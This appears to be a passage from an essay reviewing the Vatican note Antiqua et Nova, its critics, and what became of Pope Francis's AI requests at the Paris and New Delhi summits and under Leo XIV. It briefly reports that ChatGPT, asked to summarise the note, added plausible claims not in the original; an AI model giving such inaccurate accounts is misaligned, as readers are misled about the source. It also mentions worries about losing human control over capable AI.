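Someone who defines intelligence by performance can reply that the dicasteries have changed the subject. If a machine diagnoses illnesses as well as a doctor does, they might argue, denying that it is intelligent does not help the patient. *AGI as Second Being* (2025), a philosophical paper that rejects this functionalist view, grants that it is clear and based on what anyone can observe. The paper's own objection, which does not depend on religious belief, is that two systems might behave identically even if one connects its reasons and the other only parrots, and we would credit only the first with understanding. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise distinguishes AI models that match human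 outputs from models that must also resemble the mind's inner processes, and reports wide criticism of the idea that matching inputs and outputs is enough to explain the mind.

These replies work against people who look only at outputs, but functionalist philosophers such as Hilary Putnam cared about how mental states cause one another and lead to action. By that standard a parrot fails, but a machine with the right internal organisation would think, whatever it was made of. The dicasteries assert the opposite without arguing for it, writing in a footnote to paragraph 10 that a future AGI, even if it appeared truly intelligent, "would still remain functional in nature".

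Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, had already criticised a similar claim, that human-level AI on ordinary computers could not be conscious. He drew on a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a person's brain cells. If every part does exactly what the old cell did, the person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to say when the mind would disappear. He advised waiting for human-level AI before deciding. The dicasteries can answer that the intellect belongs to the soul, which no arrangement of parts could produce, but that will persuade only readers who already believe in a soul.

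Other critics accept much of the note but find it incomplete. The Viennese social ethicist Alexander Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), argues that people have always needed tools to get at the truth, so no human view of reality is free of technology. He also thinks that an account of people as relational should address how our relationships with machines change the way we see ourselves. Politically, he objects that the dicasteries identify the concentration of power without proposing a remedy, and ignore the debate on global regulation. This is slightly unfair, since the dicasteries call for a ban on autonomous weapons and make several requests for regulation. But he is right about the main gap. The dicasteries quote Francis's World Day of Peace message many times but never take up its proposal for a binding treaty.

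Mark Graves, a computer scientist and theologian, objects to describing AI as only a tool. In AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence* (2025), he argues that AI has a kind of body in its hardware, increasingly acts on its own, and needs moral guidance itself. The dicasteries would resist calling a machine a moral agent because people could then shift blame onto it, which the dicasteries reject in paragraph 111. But developers can train a system to act well while remaining fully responsible for it, so Graves's practical advice is compatible with the note.

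Graves also had ChatGPT summarise the note. He found the summary about as good as a typical undergraduate's, except that he had to delete plausible statements that were not in the original, such as the claim that the note lists consciousness as a feature of human intelligence.

Writing in Commonweal in February 2025, Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University finds the distinction between people and machines convincing. He thinks the dicasteries underestimate how well AI will imitate a caring person, though they do warn about simulated companionship. He argues that even an imitation can change people's lives, and he wants its psychological and social effects regulated, especially those on the young.

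A later commentary in the National Catholic Reporter rejects the sharp division altogether, treating technology as part of evolution and intelligence as a spectrum that different kinds of system can share. *AI and the Vatican* defends the division by arguing that the difference is one of substance, not degree. A high-speed train is far faster than a person on foot, but somebody still has to decide which cities it should connect. The comparison suits a program that carries out instructions, but it works less well for AI agents that receive a broad aim and work out most of the steps themselves.

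Readers outside Christianity have found common ground with the note. Travagnin (2026), in *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"*, notes that Chinese has different words for wisdom and for intelligence as capability, and that Confucian thinkers also understand people in terms of their relationships. She leaves open whether those relationships could include artificial beings.

### How the note reads in late 2026

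Antiqua et Nova describes current systems in paragraph 8 as "narrow" AI, built for limited functions such as translating, classifying images or answering questions. That description was already out of date in January 2025, when a single chatbot could do all three. As of December 2026, general-purpose models write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

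Some of the limits that paragraphs 30 to 33 place on AI have held up better than others. The dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and the word "currently" leaves room for change. They also confine AI to a "logical-mathematical framework" and credit human intelligence with surprising insights. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, an article for the Vatican's newspaper, summarised the note as denying that AI has any truly intuitive or creative capacity. That claim would have been badly wrong about mathematics if taken as a forecast of what AI could produce.

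The dicasteries were more careful. They acknowledge in paragraph 3 that AI often rivals or surpasses people in generating new work, and in a footnote they tie the full realisation of creativity to "personal subjectivity", a point of view that belongs to someone. No test result can settle this claim, because it is about personhood. The same is true of paragraph 33, on learning from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, since a model can describe being ill very well without ever having been ill. The note therefore gives less support than Banchoff suggests for doubting that human-level AI will arrive. It gives reasons to deny that such a system would be a person, but very few for predicting what it will be unable to do.

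*Intellectus* is harder to place on one side or the other. *Integral Intelligence* (2026), an essay by a Catholic AI specialist, suggests that models that reason in steps imitate *ratio* but lack the direct grasp of truth beneath it. If that grasp makes no difference to what a mind can achieve, nobody could detect its absence in a machine. If it does, for instance in finding the idea behind a new proof, the mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence that machines have something like it.

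The rule on responsibility also becomes harder to apply as AI performs better. An official can take responsibility for a recommendation after checking it, but few officials could check a day's worth of skilled work by an AI agent before every decision. The dicasteries recognized in paragraph 45 that control might weaken in this way but offered no method for keeping it.

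## What happened to the message's requests

The Holy See joined the Paris statement, the summit's closing declaration, on 11 February 2025, the same day it released Francis's message. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 states, including the Holy See (as "Vatican"), plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India and Brazil signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported.

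The statement has no more legal force than the message. The signatories set out priorities and welcomed several projects, most of which the French hosts had prepared.

### Reactions to the summit

Francis praised the summit as "healthy politics", but US Vice President JD Vance wanted governments to do less. He warned European leaders against "overly precautionary" regulation, according to *US and UK Refuse to Sign AI Safety Declaration at Paris Summit*, a post by Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers.

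Vance also rejected the fear that AI would take people's jobs. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes him as saying that it "will never replace human beings," and he expected it to make workers more productive. Two weeks earlier, in *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries had treated replacing workers as a goal that companies might choose and should reject. A rule against replacing workers would be unnecessary if Vance was right that it could not happen.

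The British government gave different reasons for not signing the statement. It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. It did sign a separate agreement on sustainability at the summit.

People worried about the most capable AI models thought the statement was too weak. Dario Amodei's complaint of a "missed opportunity" was one of several. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The criticism was fair on safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies and governments had made there, but added no comparable ones.

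CSIS, a Washington think tank, also notes that some side events in Paris were about loss of human control. Speakers there worried that people might become unable to correct or stop a very capable AI system. Francis's own examples about human control were a judge who follows a program's prediction and a soldier who leaves the decision to kill to a machine. In both cases, people can still overrule the system but may stop doing so.

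### The public-interest AI platform

This request has the clearest match in the Paris statement. The signatories announced that "founding members" had launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support existing public and private projects and reduce duplication among them. It would help with data, model development, computing power, training, auditing and finance.

Current AI, the organisation set up to do this work, started with an announced $400 million. The French government, philanthropic foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce backed it, and its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. France had planned it before Francis wrote to Macron, so his message did not prompt its creation.

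The sum is small beside the tens of billions of dollars that each of the largest technology companies was already spending on data centres every year, so Current AI could not compete with them in building the most capable models. It could do much more towards Francis's wish that every people contribute to the data AI uses, because recording speakers of a neglected language and publishing the results costs very little compared with training a leading model.

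An announced sum is only a promise, though, and does not show how much money has reached projects in poor countries. Like Francis's message, the Paris statement leaves open who will own the data and how much say poorer countries will have over spending. The signatories wanted the platform to work "for all and by all", but they set no rules to guarantee this. Signing the statement also did not make a country, or the Holy See, a founding member.

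Francis gave the protection of languages and cultures as one of his main reasons for wanting AI to reach every nation. The signatories mentioned linguistic diversity only once, in a long list of subjects for further reflection on AI governance.

### Energy

Francis had asked only that people not overlook how much energy AI infrastructure uses. The Paris signatories went a little further and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact, to be run with the International Energy Agency. They also wanted to encourage investment in more sustainable hardware and models. Alongside the statement, France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a voluntary group of companies, governments and international organisations.

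The agency opened its observatory in April 2025. That month it projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024, and that AI would be the main cause of the growth. The message contained no such figures, which governments need to plan power grids or set standards. But neither the observatory nor the coalition can require a company to use less electricity.

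France took up the problem again in a submission to the United Nations on military AI, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*. France warned that competition to build ever more powerful generative models was driving exponential use of energy and cooling water, and that these resources were finite. This warning was stronger than the one Francis sent to Macron.

### Human control

Francis put human control first in his message, but the Paris statement does not contain the phrase. The signatories asked for AI to be "human-centric", a term that could describe almost any product people find useful. A note above the statement restricts it to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits, so it does not cover the weapons that Francis wanted banned when he spoke to the G7.

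France addressed weapons in a separate declaration on keeping human control over weapon systems that use AI. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by the Dutch security think tank HCSS, counts 26 mainly European signatories, while France's submission to the UN gives 28 supporting countries. Neither count shows whether the Holy See was one of them.

According to France's summary of the declaration, countries commit not to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating "totalement" (completely) outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The word "completely" limits this commitment considerably, because a weapon whose human supervisor has no time to intervene is arguably not completely outside human control.

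In an amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the left-wing party La France insoumise later described the declaration as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons. This is correct only under France's narrow definition of such weapons, which *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (Pribetich, 2026) explains. France rejects systems that can change the terms of their own mission or act without human approval. It accepts weapons with some autonomous functions if people define in advance how the weapon may be used and keep the final decision to attack.

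Pierre Pribetich, a member of the French parliament, thinks this distinction is too formal because a state could build a weapon just inside the permitted limit and give it more autonomy once a war began. He also warns that operators may end up approving decisions that software has already largely made. Francis's French request for "contrôle significatif" addresses this danger better than the English "proper human control".

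The Holy See had been asking for stricter rules before the Paris summit. In a 2024 statement to a UN expert group on autonomous weapons, it quoted Francis's G7 speech and called for a legally binding instrument and an immediate moratorium until states agreed on one. It also told a UN disarmament committee that it supported the Secretary-General's target of concluding a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or supervision.

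The Holy See (2025) repeated the request under Leo XIV. In a statement to the Security Council on 25 September 2025, it supported a moratorium on the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons. It also wanted a binding instrument to keep decisions over life and death under "meaningful human control", the standard phrase that Francis's English translators had avoided. The statement cited *Antiqua et Nova* on the moral judgement that machines lack, and also warned about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

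Progress at the UN has been slow. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes more than a decade of talks. States agree that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, but they disagree about how much human control this requires.

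In 2025 many of them came to support the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the necessary degree of control to vary. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea might need less supervision than one that searches for targets in a city. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argue that the existing laws of war already imply such control. The United States regards it as useful guidance, not a legal requirement.

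That September, 42 states, including France, said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. More states support a binding one, 130 according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). But the expert group works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up the rest. Pribetich reported in June 2026 that states had still not opened treaty negotiations, and they were due to consider doing so in Geneva in November. Even if they had decided to begin then, it would have been too late to meet the Secretary-General's target.

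### Social effects and the New Delhi summit

Francis wanted later summits to study AI's effects on human relationships, information and education. The Paris signatories did not mention human relationships, but they promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They also wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, including its effects on training and education.

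The next summit in the series took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Indian officials presented it as a chance to amplify the voices of developing countries, according to *AI summit brings investment and regulatory challenges to India* (Casadei, 2026), a report for the Catholic agency AsiaNews. *India's AI Summit 2026 to Champion Inclusive, Planet-Centric Tech Governance*, a preview by New Kerala, listed governance, healthcare, agriculture and education as areas where the organisers wanted practical results.

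Education was therefore on the agenda, but mainly as a field where AI could be useful. Francis was more concerned with whether students would still think for themselves, and a summit could promote AI tutors in every school without examining that question. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. That shift fits Francis's hope that poor countries would benefit from AI much better than it fits his request for research into AI's social effects.

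It is unclear whether the Holy See attended the New Delhi summit, sent it a message or signed any document there. It did take a visible part in the AI for Good summits, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, holds in Geneva. The Paris signatories had named the 2025 AI for Good summit as one place to follow up on their commitments.

### Leo XIV takes up the subject

In July 2025, two months after Leo became pope, Cardinal Parolin signed a message to that summit on his behalf, and Archbishop Balestrero read it to the participants. The message repeated several of Francis's themes. It said that about 2.6 billion people, many of them in rural and poor areas, still lacked access to communication technologies. It also said that AI could not form genuine relationships.

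Leo was more direct about regulation than Francis had been in his Paris message. In the text Parolin signed, Leo asked for regulatory frameworks centred on the human person and for "coordinated local and global governance of AI".

Leo then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented on 25 May 2026. In a message to the 2026 AI for Good summit, he explained through Parolin that the encyclical had grown out of listening to engineers, public officials, parents and teachers, and out of troubling accounts of the misuse of algorithms and the loss of human agency "in critical areas" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*).

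Leo appealed for the "most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the appeal the day after its presentation. He wanted responsibility to be clear at every stage, from designing a system to relying on it for a decision. *Antiqua et Nova* contains the same principle, but Leo applied it specifically to war.

The Holy See's mission in Geneva organised a public discussion of the encyclical at the AI for Good summit on 8 July. Christus Liberat's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026) records that the summit directly followed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and that the two events together drew more than 12,000 participants from over 170 countries. The Paris signatories, including the Holy See, had reaffirmed their commitment to starting that dialogue, so governments followed through on at least this point.

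A week later the Vatican hosted a meeting in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. Around 200 people took part, including 30 Nobel laureates, about 20 leading AI researchers and several former heads of state, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). The meeting ended on 16 July with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, signed at Rome's city hall.

The experts who signed the Rome declaration warned that AI in nuclear systems could shorten or displace human judgement during a crisis. Adibuah reported for EWTN News, in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*, that they asked for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons and a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time. Francis did not ask for a slowdown, or anything like it, in his Paris message.

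The Rome declaration expresses its signatories' views and is not a teaching document of the Church. The Holy See's hospitality suggests sympathy with their aims, but does not commit it to each demand. At the signing, Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who governs the diocese of Rome on the pope's behalf, made the more familiar point that no machine or algorithm should be at the centre of decisions on which humanity's survival depends.

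Leo himself was more moderate when he addressed Catholic legislators on 21 August 2026. He told them that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (Holy See, 2026), which is close to what Francis had written to Macron. But he also said that good laws should protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, require transparency and strengthen democratic institutions. He called for independent oversight, which the Paris message did not mention.
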